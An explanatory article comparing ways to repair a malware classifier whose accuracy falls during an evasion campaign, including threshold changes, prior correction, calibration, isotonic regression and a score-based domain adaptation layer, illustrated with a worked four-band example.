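# Repairing a classifier under attack: score corrections, domain adaptation and adversarial retraining compared

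## How a classifier scores inputs and how attacks degrade it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as files into clean and malicious, emails into wanted and spam, or login photographs into genuine and fake. It learns a sorting rule from labelled examples, and its operators then run it on unlabelled inputs. Anyone who profits from a mistake has a reason to look for inputs that the rule gets wrong. For instance, a malware author can alter a program so that a detector passes it but it still does the same harm. Researchers showed this weakness in spam filters in 2004 and in neural networks (the layered models behind most image recognition) in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

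One such input does little damage, but many can make a detector's accuracy collapse while it is in service. To repair it, operators can correct its scores, transform inputs before they reach it, adapt the model to the new data, or retrain it on attack examples. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019), from the security company Symantec, proposes a lightweight score correction that adds a small function to a detector's output for as long as an attack lasts. How much any repair can recover depends on how the attack has changed the scores.

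### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A two-class classifier gives each input one number, called its score. In a malware detector, where malicious files are the positive class and clean files the negative class, a higher score means the file is more likely to be malicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it.

This example uses a detector whose scores fall into four bands, from A (lowest) to D (highest). The figures are invented and small enough to check by hand.

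| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files, per 100 | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Malicious files in normal times, per 100 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 |

With the threshold between B and C, the detector flags bands C and D. It catches 20 + 70 = 90 of every 100 malicious files, a true-positive rate of 90%. It also flags 8 + 2 = 10 of every 100 clean files, a false-positive rate of 10%. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, call these two rates the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and medical writers call the true-positive rate sensitivity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate, here (90% + 90%) / 2 = 90%. It gives the two classes equal weight however many files each contains.

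The operator chooses the threshold. Flagging only band D would catch 70% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 2%, while flagging bands B, C and D would catch 98% at a rate of 30%. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the closer it runs to the upper left corner, the better the detector. Four bands give only a few points, joined by straight lines. Gneiting and Vogel explain that an operator who chose at random between two neighbouring thresholds would get average rates that lie somewhere on the line between their points.

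A single figure often stands in for the whole curve. This is the AUC, the area under it, and it equals the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random clean one. Ties count half, so that the formula, as *FROC* (2024) gives it, is

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

where S₁ is the score of a random malicious file and S₀ that of a random clean one. The half amounts to breaking ties by coin toss. Many authors leave the term out because ties are usually rare, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) remarks, but with four bands they are common and the term matters. A malicious file in band D outscores the 98% of clean files in A, B and C and ties with the other 2%, so it wins 98% + 1% = 99% of the time. The same reckoning gives 94% for a file in C, 80% in B and 35% in A. Weighting each by the share of malicious files in its band:

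0.70 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.952

A perfect detector would reach 1, and one that guessed would reach 0.5.

Real detectors do better than the invented one. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a decision-tree model on 2.6 million files from one year and tested it on 606,000 files from the following twelve weeks. The model caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper gives its AUC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another, both close to perfect.

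### How common each class is

Nothing so far depends on how many of the arriving files are malicious. That share is the class prior, and operators need it in order to say what a flag is worth. The probability that a file is malicious, given its score, is the posterior. Bayes' theorem gives it for each band:

P(malicious | band) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)c)

where π is the prior, and m and c are the shares of malicious and of clean files that fall in the band. If half of all files are malicious, a file in band D is malicious with probability 70 / (70 + 2), or 97%. If only one file in a hundred is malicious, the probability drops to 26%, though the detector has not changed at all. In that second setting, 10,000 files include 100 malicious ones and 9,900 clean ones. Flagging C and D catches 90 of the malicious files and raises 990 false alarms, eleven for every catch.

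This is why security firms run their detectors at much stricter settings than textbook ones. According to Joyce and colleagues, many malware detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Echauz and colleagues describe a well-trained detector in its intended environment as one that catches more than 95% of malicious files while staying below that rate. A high AUC does not guarantee this performance, because it also counts thresholds that no operator would use.

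### Evasion, campaigns and ordinary change

Every detector makes some mistakes even when no one is attacking it. Echauz and colleagues built a deliberately weak malware detector for their experiments, and on ordinary test data it misclassified 357 of 2,000 clean files and 498 of 2,000 malicious ones. Some of these natural errors come with high confidence, as errors caused by an attacker can.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong while its true class stays the same. One evading file among thousands barely changes the overall distribution of scores, so an operator who watches only that distribution will not notice it. An attack campaign consists of enough evasion attempts over a period to change the distribution. The campaign lowers the detector's accuracy, but an operator can measure the change in the distribution and respond to it.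 Some attackers make malicious files look clean, and others make clean files look malicious so that the detector's users stop trusting its alarms.

Figures from live systems are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-verification steps in the second half of 2020. That number is large, but it counts attempts rather than successes, and the total number of checks is not given. They also cite an examination of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). Of 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain, 100, or about 2%, were deliberate evasions. Pages that fooled the system outright would not have been among those images, so the true share could be higher or lower. The evasions were simple and showed no sign of the optimisation methods common in research.

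Data also changes when nobody is attacking the detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes how malware authors fix bugs, add functions and switch to new compilers. A detector trained on last year's files gradually becomes less accurate. The security literature calls this concept drift. In malware, it is hard to separate cleanly from evasion because some of the changes are responses to detectors. *Trident* (2026) notes that developers often check early versions against public scanning tools before release. Experts usually handle drift by labeling a selection of new files from time to time and retraining the detector on them. Whether this also protects against deliberate evasion is a different question, and Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) point out in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that researchers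 have mostly studied the two problems separately.

In tests by Joyce and colleagues, twelve weeks of ordinary drift left their detector nearly perfect. They then tested it on the usual clean files and about 6,300 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected at first. AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. The area under the precision-recall curve, which also reflects the share of flagged files that are malicious, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that second fall comes from the mix of files, since malicious files made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of this one. A better comparison is with a test that included 2,709 files from malware families missing from the training data. These made up less than 1% of that test, which should have lowered the area further, yet it was 0.8992. Files that had evaded other products were therefore much harder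 for this detector than files from families it had not been trained on. They were still not an attack on this detector, because their makers had never tried to evade it.

Statisticians have names for these changes, which they define on the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Any change in that distribution is dataset shift, in the definition that *Shift Happens* (2021) uses. Three special cases matter:

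- Prior probability shift: the class shares P(Y) change, and the inputs within each class look as they did before. More malware arrives, say, but it is the same malware.
- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs P(X) changes, and the posterior P(Y|X) for any given input does not.
- Concept shift: the inputs within each class and the posterior both change, while either P(Y) or P(X) stays the same.

Researchers have not settled on terminology. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and malware researchers tend to use the phrase just as broadly.

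Prior probability shift is the mildest of the three for a detector. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that it alters the posterior, and the earlier calculation for one malicious file in a hundred showed by how much. But unlike a campaign, it leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because both of the curve's axes are rates within a class. According to Echauz and colleagues, the operator only has to move to a different point on the curve.

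In a poisoning attack, as Vassilev and colleagues use the term, the attacker interferes with training, for example by inserting or altering training examples, whereas an evasion attack targets a model that is already trained. All the repairs compared in the following sections assume intact training data. A poisoned model may have learned a wrong rule from the start, and correcting its scores during an attack would not remove that rule.

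### The four bands under attack

Suppose attackers target the invented detector by altering many of their files to score just below the threshold. Of every 100 malicious files, 2 now fall in band A, 60 in B, 3 in C and 35 in D. Clean files score as before.

The rule "flag C and D" catches 3 + 35 = 38% of malicious files, down from 90%. The false-positive rate is still 10%, so balanced accuracy falls from 90% to (38% + 90%) / 2 = 64%. For the AUC, a malicious file in each band has the same chance of outscoring a clean file as it had before, and only the weights change:

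0.35 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.94 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.862

The damage looks much smaller when measured by AUC than by miss rate. The AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.862, which is a change from "very strong" to "strong" on the scale Gneiting and Vogel propose. But the detector now misses 62 of every 100 malicious files, up from 10. The AUC stays high because a malicious file in band B still scores higher than the 70% of clean files in band A, but an operator whose threshold is above band B will miss that file.

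The posterior shows where the harm lies. With equal numbers of clean and malicious files, it changes as follows.

| Band | Malicious files per 100, normal | Malicious files per 100, campaign | Posterior, normal | Posterior, campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3% | 3% |
| B | 8 | 60 | 29% | 75% |
| C | 20 | 3 | 71% | 27% |
| D | 70 | 35 | 97% | 95% |

Outside the campaign, a file in a higher band is always more likely to be malicious. During the campaign, a file in B is far more likely to be malicious than a file in C, yet the detector passes B and flags C. The ROC curve sags at the corresponding place. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate drops from 90% to 38%, but at a false-positive rate of 30% it remains 98%. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve is concave if and only if the posterior probability that a file is malicious never falls as the score rises.

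If the class prior has not changed, this campaign is a concept shift with respect to the score. At the level of whole files, it can also be described as covariate shift, because each file's true class is unchanged and only the mix of files is different. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* reports a classification of malware drift that places packed and evolved variants of known malware under covariate shift. Both descriptions are correct because the score reduces a whole file to one number, so files that an analyst could tell apart can receive the same score.

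The example makes the defender's task easier in one respect, because the evading files stop just short of the threshold. An attack can push scores much further. An altered image has to look the same to a person, which tends to keep the change small and the score near the threshold, but an altered malicious file only has to keep working. In a malware test by Echauz and colleagues, the campaign consisted of files that the detector got wrong with high confidence, and their scores clustered at the far ends of the range.

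### Where a repair can act, and how to judge it

An operator can intervene in four ways. Score repairs leave the model unchanged and either move the threshold or pass the model's output score through a new function. Input repairs alter each file or image before classification to remove the attacker's changes. Adaptation updates the deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it now receives. Retraining changes the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) using labelled attack examples, as in adversarial training, where the training data includes inputs altered to cause errors.

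Five questions apply to each repair, the first being what it restores. A repair may restore a usable decision rule without restoring the information that the attack destroyed. In the four-band example, an evading file and an ordinary clean file in band B have the same score, so no function of that score can tell them apart. A repair that works on the input or the model can still use the rest of the file. The metric used to report a gain also matters, because the campaign changed AUC, balanced accuracy and the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate by very different amounts.

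Calculating the posteriors in the table requires knowing which of the recent files were malicious. Echauz and colleagues put the delay in getting labels at under a second for a device that can consult an online reputation service and up to days for machines that are rarely connected. Settled labels take longer. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as clean only if no antivirus product detected it on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and they collected the final results after 90 days or more. Researchers building a dataset can wait that long, but an operator in the middle of an attack campaign has to work with provisional labels, some of them wrong, or pay for expert analysis, which Li and colleagues describe as too slow to keep up with the volume of new files.

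Speed includes the wait for labels as well as computing time, so a method that runs in seconds is still slow if it needs a week's labels. Reversibility matters because campaigns end. A correction fitted to the campaign posteriors would treat band B as dangerous, but in normal times 20% of clean files score there. Removing a correction function from the classifier's output takes a moment, while undoing changes to the model's weights requires having kept the old version and knowing when to restore it.

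The last question is whether the repair survives an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Attackers who learn that band B now raises an alarm can aim for another band. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have a history of publishing defences after testing them against fairly weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later break those defences. They want every new defence tested against strong adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it.

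## Moving the threshold and recalibrating scores

The repairs that need the least computation move the threshold or pass the score through a simple function fitted to recent data. Both take only seconds. How much they help depends on whether a higher score still means a greater chance that the file is malicious. In the four-band campaign it does not, because the attackers have concentrated their files in band B, just below the threshold.

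### Choosing a new threshold

Four bands leave the operator three thresholds worth considering. During the campaign they give these results.

| Flagged bands | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 35% | 2% | 66.5% |
| C, D | 38% | 10% | 64% |
| B, C, D | 98% | 30% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold by one band raises balanced accuracy from 64% to 84%, compared with 90% before the attack, but it also flags the clean files in band B. If one file in a hundred is malicious, the new threshold catches 60 more malicious files per 10,000 files and raises 1,980 more false alarms. An operator who has to keep the false-positive rate below 0.1% cannot use it. Attackers can also respond by pushing their band B files down into band A. The lowered threshold then catches 38% of malicious files again, still with 30% false positives. Balanced accuracy drops to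 54%, and the only lower threshold left flags every file.

The choice of threshold matters a lot even without an attack. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) compared two models over a range of relative weights for the two kinds of error. Model A ranked inputs better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5, A had the higher expected loss, 0.510 against 0.375. When they instead set the share of flagged inputs according to the relative weights, without changing either model, A's loss dropped to 0.188 and B's to 0.248.

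An operator needs recent labels from both classes to pick the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. Holding a chosen false-positive rate requires only clean files, and old ones will do because the scores of clean files haven't changed in this campaign. The sample must be large, since at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 clean files contain about ten false alarms, a small number on which to base a threshold. If the attackers are making clean files look malicious, the old sample no longer represents current clean files.

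### Correcting for a changed class share

When only the share of malicious files has changed, the operator can correct the posteriors exactly. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula:

η_new = (q/p) η / [ (q/p) η + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) (1 − η) ]

Here η is the old posterior, p is the old class prior and q is the new one. The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability that a file is malicious divided by the probability that it is clean. The correction multiplies every file's odds by the same factor, the new prior odds divided by the old. For example, when the malicious share drops from 50% to 1%, the factor is 1/99, which is why band D's posterior fell from 97% to 26% earlier.

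The correction needs no labels if the operator can estimate q from unlabelled files, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes two common ways to do so. One uses the detector's known error rates. If it flags a share r of all files, the estimate is

q = (r − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The other is an expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure published by Saerens and colleagues in 2002. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes it as starting from the training prior and computing a corrected posterior for every file. EM then takes the average of those posteriors as its new estimate of the prior, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. It uses only the scores, so large inputs do not slow it down. In that paper's experiments, EM on well-calibrated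 scores also beat methods that retrain the classifier with reweighted examples. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that EM needs a classifier that is fully calibrated and still reasonably accurate on the new data, and that later work rarely mentions the accuracy condition.

A campaign violates that condition. Suppose half of all files are malicious both before and during the attack. The detector flags 50% of files before the attack but only (38% + 10%) / 2 = 24% during it. The error-rate formula then gives a malicious share of (24% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 17.5%, and EM converges to about 24%. Both methods count the evading files as clean. Correcting the posteriors with the EM estimate lowers band C from 71% to 45%, so a detector that flags anything above 50% would flag only band D during the attack.

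A small labelled sample guards against this mistake. As Tasche notes, a pure change of prior does not change AUC, so a fall in AUC like the one in the campaign means that something other than the prior has changed.

### Logistic and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the files it gives a 70% probability of being malicious, 70% really are. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) point out in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. In a city where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

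Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, turns a score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b)))

The operator chooses a and b to fit a set of labelled files not used in training. Temperature scaling is simpler, dividing the network's raw outputs by one number T, also chosen on labelled data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) called it the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested, and often the most effective. It helps little against evasion. As *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes, temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a two-class detector that flags anything above 50% makes the same decisions afterwards. Logistic scaling can change those decisions, because b moves the point where the probability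 crosses 50%.

Both methods correct the scores for data like the data they were fitted on. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested calibration methods on increasingly corrupted images. The methods worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but helped less as the corruption grew, and under severe corruption some made the probabilities worse. The corruptions were not attacks, but the results suggest that calibration fitted before an attack campaign would help little during one.

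Fitting on labelled campaign files is more promising. With bands A to D numbered 1 to 4 and classes of equal size, logistic scaling gives probabilities of about 15%, 54%, 88% and 98%. A 50% threshold would then flag B, C and D, which is the best result any threshold can achieve. But band C gets 88% when only 27% of its files are malicious. More labels would not fix this, because an increasing curve cannot give C a lower probability than B.

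### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

Prior correction, temperature scaling and logistic scaling with a positive a are all strictly increasing transformations, so they never reverse the order of two scores or create a tie. No such transformation can change the ROC curve or the AUC.

Let g be such a function. A score s is above a threshold t exactly when g(s) is above g(t), so flagging scores above t selects the same files as flagging transformed scores above g(t). A threshold between two neighbouring transformed scores also selects the same files as one between the two original scores. The possible sets of flagged files are therefore the same before and after the transformation. Each set keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates, so the curve is unchanged. If a malicious file has score S₁ and a clean file has score S₀, then g(S₁) > g(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀, and the transformed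 scores are tied exactly when the originals were, so both terms in the AUC formula keep their values.

Rescaling can therefore give the operator a different balance between the two kinds of error. It can also restore calibrated probabilities if the true posterior still rises with the score, but it cannot separate the classes any better. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Meta to correcting imperfect measurements, says that no adjustment after the fact will fix poor discrimination and that the user has to replace or retrain the model.

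The proof assumes that one function applies to every file. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, note that separate monotone functions for separate groups can change the overall ranking. For example, an operator who corrects scores for email attachments and downloads separately might gain some AUC, because a file's source adds information that the score lacks. But the operator then has to divide the labels among the groups, leaving fewer for each group.

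### Isotonic regression and the convex hull

Isotonic regression fits the best function that never decreases, rather than an S-shaped curve. It can create ties between scores, which can change the ROC curve. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, goes through the scores from lowest to highest and compares the malicious share at each with the share at the next. Wherever the share falls, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined share, repeating until no falls remain. Berta and colleagues note that the running time grows only in proportion to the number of files.

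In the campaign, the malicious shares in bands A to D are 3%, 75%, 27% and 95%. The fall from B to C is the only violation. Merging B and C gives a band with 63 malicious and 28 clean files per 100 files of each class, a malicious share of 63 / 91 = 69%. This lies between the shares of A and D, so the algorithm stops. The repairs so far give these posteriors.

| Band | True posterior in the campaign | Prior correction (EM) | Logistic scaling | Isotonic regression |
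|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| B | 75% | 11% | 54% | 69% |
| C | 27% | 45% | 88% | 69% |
| D | 95% | 92% | 98% | 95% |

The AUC rises. A malicious file in the merged band outscores the 70% of clean files in A and ties with the 28% in the merged band, so it wins 70% + 14% = 84% of the time:

0.35 × 0.99 + 0.63 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.883

Before the merger it was 0.862. The merger helped because the old ranking put every file in C above every file in B, although files in B were more dangerous. Merging the two groups ties their files, which does less harm than ranking them in the wrong order.

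The ROC curve shows the same thing. As the threshold moves down through a band, the curve rises by the percentage of all malicious files that fall in that band and moves right by the percentage of all clean files that do. Its slope is 35/2 = 17.5 in band D, 3/8 = 0.375 in C, 60/20 = 3 in B and 2/70 = 0.03 in A. The slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right, so the rise from 0.375 to 3 means the curve has a dent there. Merging B and C replaces the dent with a straight line from (2%, 35%) to (30%, 98%).

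Berta and colleagues prove that, on the data used for fitting, isotonic regression always turns the ROC curve into its convex hull, the tightest outline without dents. Their proof starts from a plot of the running count of malicious files against the running count of all files, from the lowest score to the highest. Isotonic regression gives each file a new score equal to the slope, at that file, of the highest convex curve that fits under this plot. Stretching and tilting the axes turns the plot into the ROC curve, and these operations preserve convex hulls. Because the hull never lies below the original ROC curve, AUC on the fitting data never falls.

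To reach a point along the new straight line, the operator flags a random fraction of the files in the merged band. Flagging all of D and 5/7 of the merged band catches 35% + 45% = 80% of malicious files, with 2% + 20% = 22% false positives. At the detector's original false-positive rate of 10%, flagging D and 2/7 of the merged band catches 53% instead of 38%. Flagging D and the whole band still gives the best balanced accuracy, 84%. The operator could reach the same points without isotonic regression by choosing at random between the thresholds "flag D" and "flag B, C and D". Isotonic regression finds which thresholds to mix and attaches probabilities to the result.

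*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves a related guarantee about decisions. However the two types of error are weighted, the corrected classifier's total weighted error on the fitting data is no higher than the original's at the same probability threshold. Neither guarantee covers later files unless they come from the same distribution, and a campaign can change from one day to the next.

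Isotonic regression also needs more labels than logistic scaling, as Darmon and colleagues point out, because it fits a whole curve rather than two numbers. Requiring the curve never to decrease keeps it from fitting noise. When Berta and colleagues calibrated a simple classifier on a standard dataset, unrestricted binning fitted the calibration data more closely as the bins got finer, but did worse on test data. Isotonic regression stopped making the bins finer at the point where test error was lowest. It can still assign a probability of exactly zero to the lowest scores, which is dangerous if an attacker can reach them. Berta and colleagues smooth the bin averages to avoid these zeros.

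*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the method to a rule of thumb that, for a good predictor, the true probability should roughly increase with the score. Evasion undermines that rule. A never-decreasing function can do no better here than treat B and C alike, so ranking B above C requires a correction that can reverse their order.

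### Setting the threshold without labels

Getting labels is the slow part of all these fits. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) identifies a broad class of changes under which unlabelled files are enough to set the threshold. The goal is to catch as many malicious files as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of all files, which suits a team that can investigate only a limited number of alerts a day.

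Scott's condition, covariate shift with posterior drift, allows the mix of inputs to change in any way. The posterior may change too, as long as the new (target) posterior is a strictly increasing function of the old (source) one. If file x was more likely to be malicious than file y before the change, it must still be more likely afterwards. Covariate shift satisfies the condition because it doesn't change the posterior. A changed class prior also satisfies it, because the correction formula is strictly increasing in the old posterior.

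The expected number of malicious files among those flagged is the sum of their target posteriors. Swapping a flagged file for an unflagged one with a higher target posterior increases that sum, so the best rule for flagging a fixed share of files is to flag those with the highest target posteriors. By assumption, the source posterior ranks files in the same order, and the operator can learn it from old labelled data. To flag 5% of files, the operator computes the source posterior for a batch of new unlabelled files and sets the threshold just below the top 5%.

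The result also needs a condition on support, the set of inputs that can occur. Every kind of file that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, because old data provide no information about files that could never have appeared in them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists the same requirement for importance weighting, an alternative method that gives more weight to old examples resembling the new data. Scott does not otherwise require the two distributions to be similar. However, the result guarantees only that the rule approaches the best possible one for the new data, and even that rule may perform poorly.

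In the four-band campaign the condition fails, because the posteriors of B and C have changed places. Counting still helps if malicious files are common. When half the files are malicious, an operator who keeps the flagged share at its usual 50% has to flag 65% of band B as well as all of C and D. This catches 77% of malicious files, with a false positive rate of 23%. When only one file in a hundred is malicious, the campaign lowers the flagged share only from 10.8% to 10.28%, because there are so few evading files. Restoring the usual share means flagging under 3% of band B, and the detector then catches about 40% of malicious files instead of 38%.

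### Why evasion breaks the assumption

Evasion initially seems ideal for Scott's theorem because it can be treated as covariate shift, with every file's true posterior unchanged.

The operator has only the model's score, not the true posterior. Scott's first convergence theorem assumes that the largest error in the estimated posterior, over all inputs, shrinks towards zero as training data grow. Ordinary testing measures the average error, which can be tiny even when a few inputs have very large errors, and attackers trying to evade the classifier look for those inputs. Many altered files also resemble nothing in the training data, so the support condition fails as well. Even if the assumption holds for the files, it can therefore fail for the scores, which are all that a threshold acts on.

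Tasche raises a similar doubt for a different reason. If the new posterior is a function of the old one, the old posterior must contain all the information the file holds about its class. Tasche calls covariate shift with posterior drift a strong assumption that may hold less often than one would hope. The assumption fails in band B, where evading and clean files share a score.

Against some attacks, moving the threshold is the only score repair worth making. Echauz and colleagues describe a hypothetical "adversarial covariate shift", in which both classes produce more ambiguous scores but the posterior at each score stays the same. The ROC curve drops, but no function of the score would rank files better than the score itself does. They think this attack is unrealistic because the attacker would have to control the whole environment, not just add files. A second case seems more likely in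 practice. In their mathematical model, when the detector gets half of all files wrong, the lowered curve has no dent to repair if malicious files make up less than about 7% or more than about 93% of the total. For many detectors, the share of malicious files is far below 7%.

### Recalibrating to a known class share

Sometimes an operator knows roughly what share of files is malicious but not which ones, just as a bank may be able to estimate next year's default rate without knowing which borrowers will default. Adjusting the posteriors until their average matches that share seems natural.

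Tasche shows that matching the average probability to the share of malicious files does not determine each file's probability. If 5% of files are malicious, one solution gives every file a probability of 5%, and another gives 5% of files a probability of one and the rest zero. Both have the right average, as do countless solutions between them.

Sensible methods still give very different results. Tasche applied eight recalibration methods to an artificial example with 17 score levels. In the example, the share of positives rises from 1% to 5% and the score distribution also changes. Seven methods matched or nearly matched the 5% target, while the prior-correction formula gave 6% because its assumption did not hold. The AUC implied by the recalibrated probabilities ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. Someone who knew the new scores and the new class share perfectly could therefore conclude that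 the classifier separated the classes moderately well or very well, depending on the method.

The same ambiguity appears in the four bands. When the two classes are equally common, the true campaign posteriors average 50%, as do those from logistic scaling and isotonic regression. The three sets differ on whether B or C is the more dangerous band, and unlabelled files cannot show which set is correct, however many are collected.

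Tasche prefers to assume that AUC has not changed, which narrows the choice and gives suitably cautious results in the lending example. An operator under attack cannot make that assumption, because the attack itself lowers AUC. Labels for a sample of campaign files, especially in the score bands just below the threshold, would supply the missing information.

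## Reversing decisions in selected score ranges

With labels for campaign files, a defender can fit a stronger correction than isotonic regression, because the corrected value can fall as well as rise as the score increases. In the four-band example, it can flag band B and pass band C, in line with the campaign posteriors. Echauz and colleagues designed such a correction for detectors that run on many separate devices. It is a function of a single number, so a central server can compute it and send it to each device. They call it a domain adaptation layer because it adapts a detector trained on one distribution (the source) to another (the target).

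### From labelled scores to a new score

The operator takes recent files whose true class is now known and plots the detector's scores for clean and malicious files in separate histograms. The operator then smooths each histogram into a density, a curve whose height shows how common each score is within the class. The density is p₀(s) for clean files and p₁(s) for malicious ones. Echauz and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve over every recorded score and averages the curves. Narrow bell curves make the density follow random variation in the sample, while wide ones can blur a cluster of evading files into the nearby scores.

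The layer replaces each score s with

r(s) = p₁(s) / (p₀(s) + p₁(s))

This is the posterior for two classes of equal size. It depends only on the ratio p₁(s)/p₀(s) and rises with it. Including the real class shares would not change the order of the files, and the operator can allow for them when choosing the threshold on r. Ordering files by this ratio gives the highest ROC curve that any function of the score can reach. If a rule instead flagged one score range and passed another with a higher ratio, swapping small pieces of the two ranges that hold equal shares of the clean files would catch more malicious files at the same false-positive rate.

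The operator flags every file whose r is above the chosen threshold, for example ½, and removes the layer once new labels show that the densities have returned to normal. Echauz and colleagues also suggest leaving the layer on permanently and refitting it as labels arrive, and they write that it would then change nothing in normal conditions. This holds for a calibrated detector with plenty of labels, but with few labels, noise in the densities could reverse decisions when nobody is attacking.

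Normally, r(s) rises with the score. Evading malware adds a hump to p₁ below the threshold, where most files used to be clean, and clean files made to look malicious add a hump to p₀ above it. If a hump is tall enough, the two densities cross in extra places, so r rises above ½, falls below it and rises again. The layer then reverses its decisions in some score ranges, flagging scores that used to pass or passing scores that used to raise an alarm. A smaller hump changes r and may reorder some files, but it reverses no decision at a threshold of ½.

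A US patent on the method, *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device* (2023), describes a server that can declare a campaign when the ROC curve develops a dent or the smoothed densities cross more than once. A device without labels can look for an unusual number of uncertain scores, such as 10,000 consecutive decisions near the threshold. Software on the device can then block its network connections or alert an administrator.

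### The repair in the four-band example

The campaign posteriors for the four bands are already based on classes of equal size, so they are also the values of r: 3% in A, 75% in B, 27% in C and 95% in D. Lowering the threshold on r now adds the bands in the order D, B, C.

| Flagged bands | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 35% | 2% | 66.5% |
| B, D | 95% | 22% | 86.5% |
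| B, C, D | 98% | 30% | 84% |

A threshold of ½ flags B and D. For the AUC, a malicious file in B now outscores the 78% of clean files in A and C and ties with the 20% in B, so it wins 88% of the time. A malicious file in C wins 74% of the time, and the figures for A and D do not change:

0.35 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.88 + 0.03 × 0.74 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.904

The uncorrected scores gave 0.862 during the campaign, isotonic regression gave 0.883, and the detector had 0.952 before the attack.

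The operator's gain depends on the acceptable false positive rate. At the original rate of 10%, flagging all of D and a random two fifths of B catches 59% of malicious files, compared with 38% without a repair and 53% with isotonic regression. Below 2%, the layer changes nothing, because D is still the most dangerous band and a strict rule flags only part of it. An operator who has to stay under 0.1% therefore gets no help in this campaign. Even the best setting creates a heavy workload. If one file in a hundred is malicious, flagging B and D in 10,000 files catches 95 of the 100 malicious files and raises 2,178 false alarms, while the old rule catches 38 and raises 990.

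### The limit for any rule that uses only the score

Any such rule flags some set of scores R. Write m(R) for the share of malicious files in that set and c(R) for the share of clean files. Then

balanced accuracy = (m(R) + 1 − c(R)) / 2 = ½ + (m(R) − c(R)) / 2

The best choice of R includes every score that is more common among malicious files than among clean ones, and leaves out every score that is less common. For that choice, m(R) − c(R) equals the total variation distance between the two score distributions, a standard measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The ceiling is therefore

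best balanced accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

Flagging at random cannot beat it, since the balanced accuracy of a random rule is an average over fixed rules.

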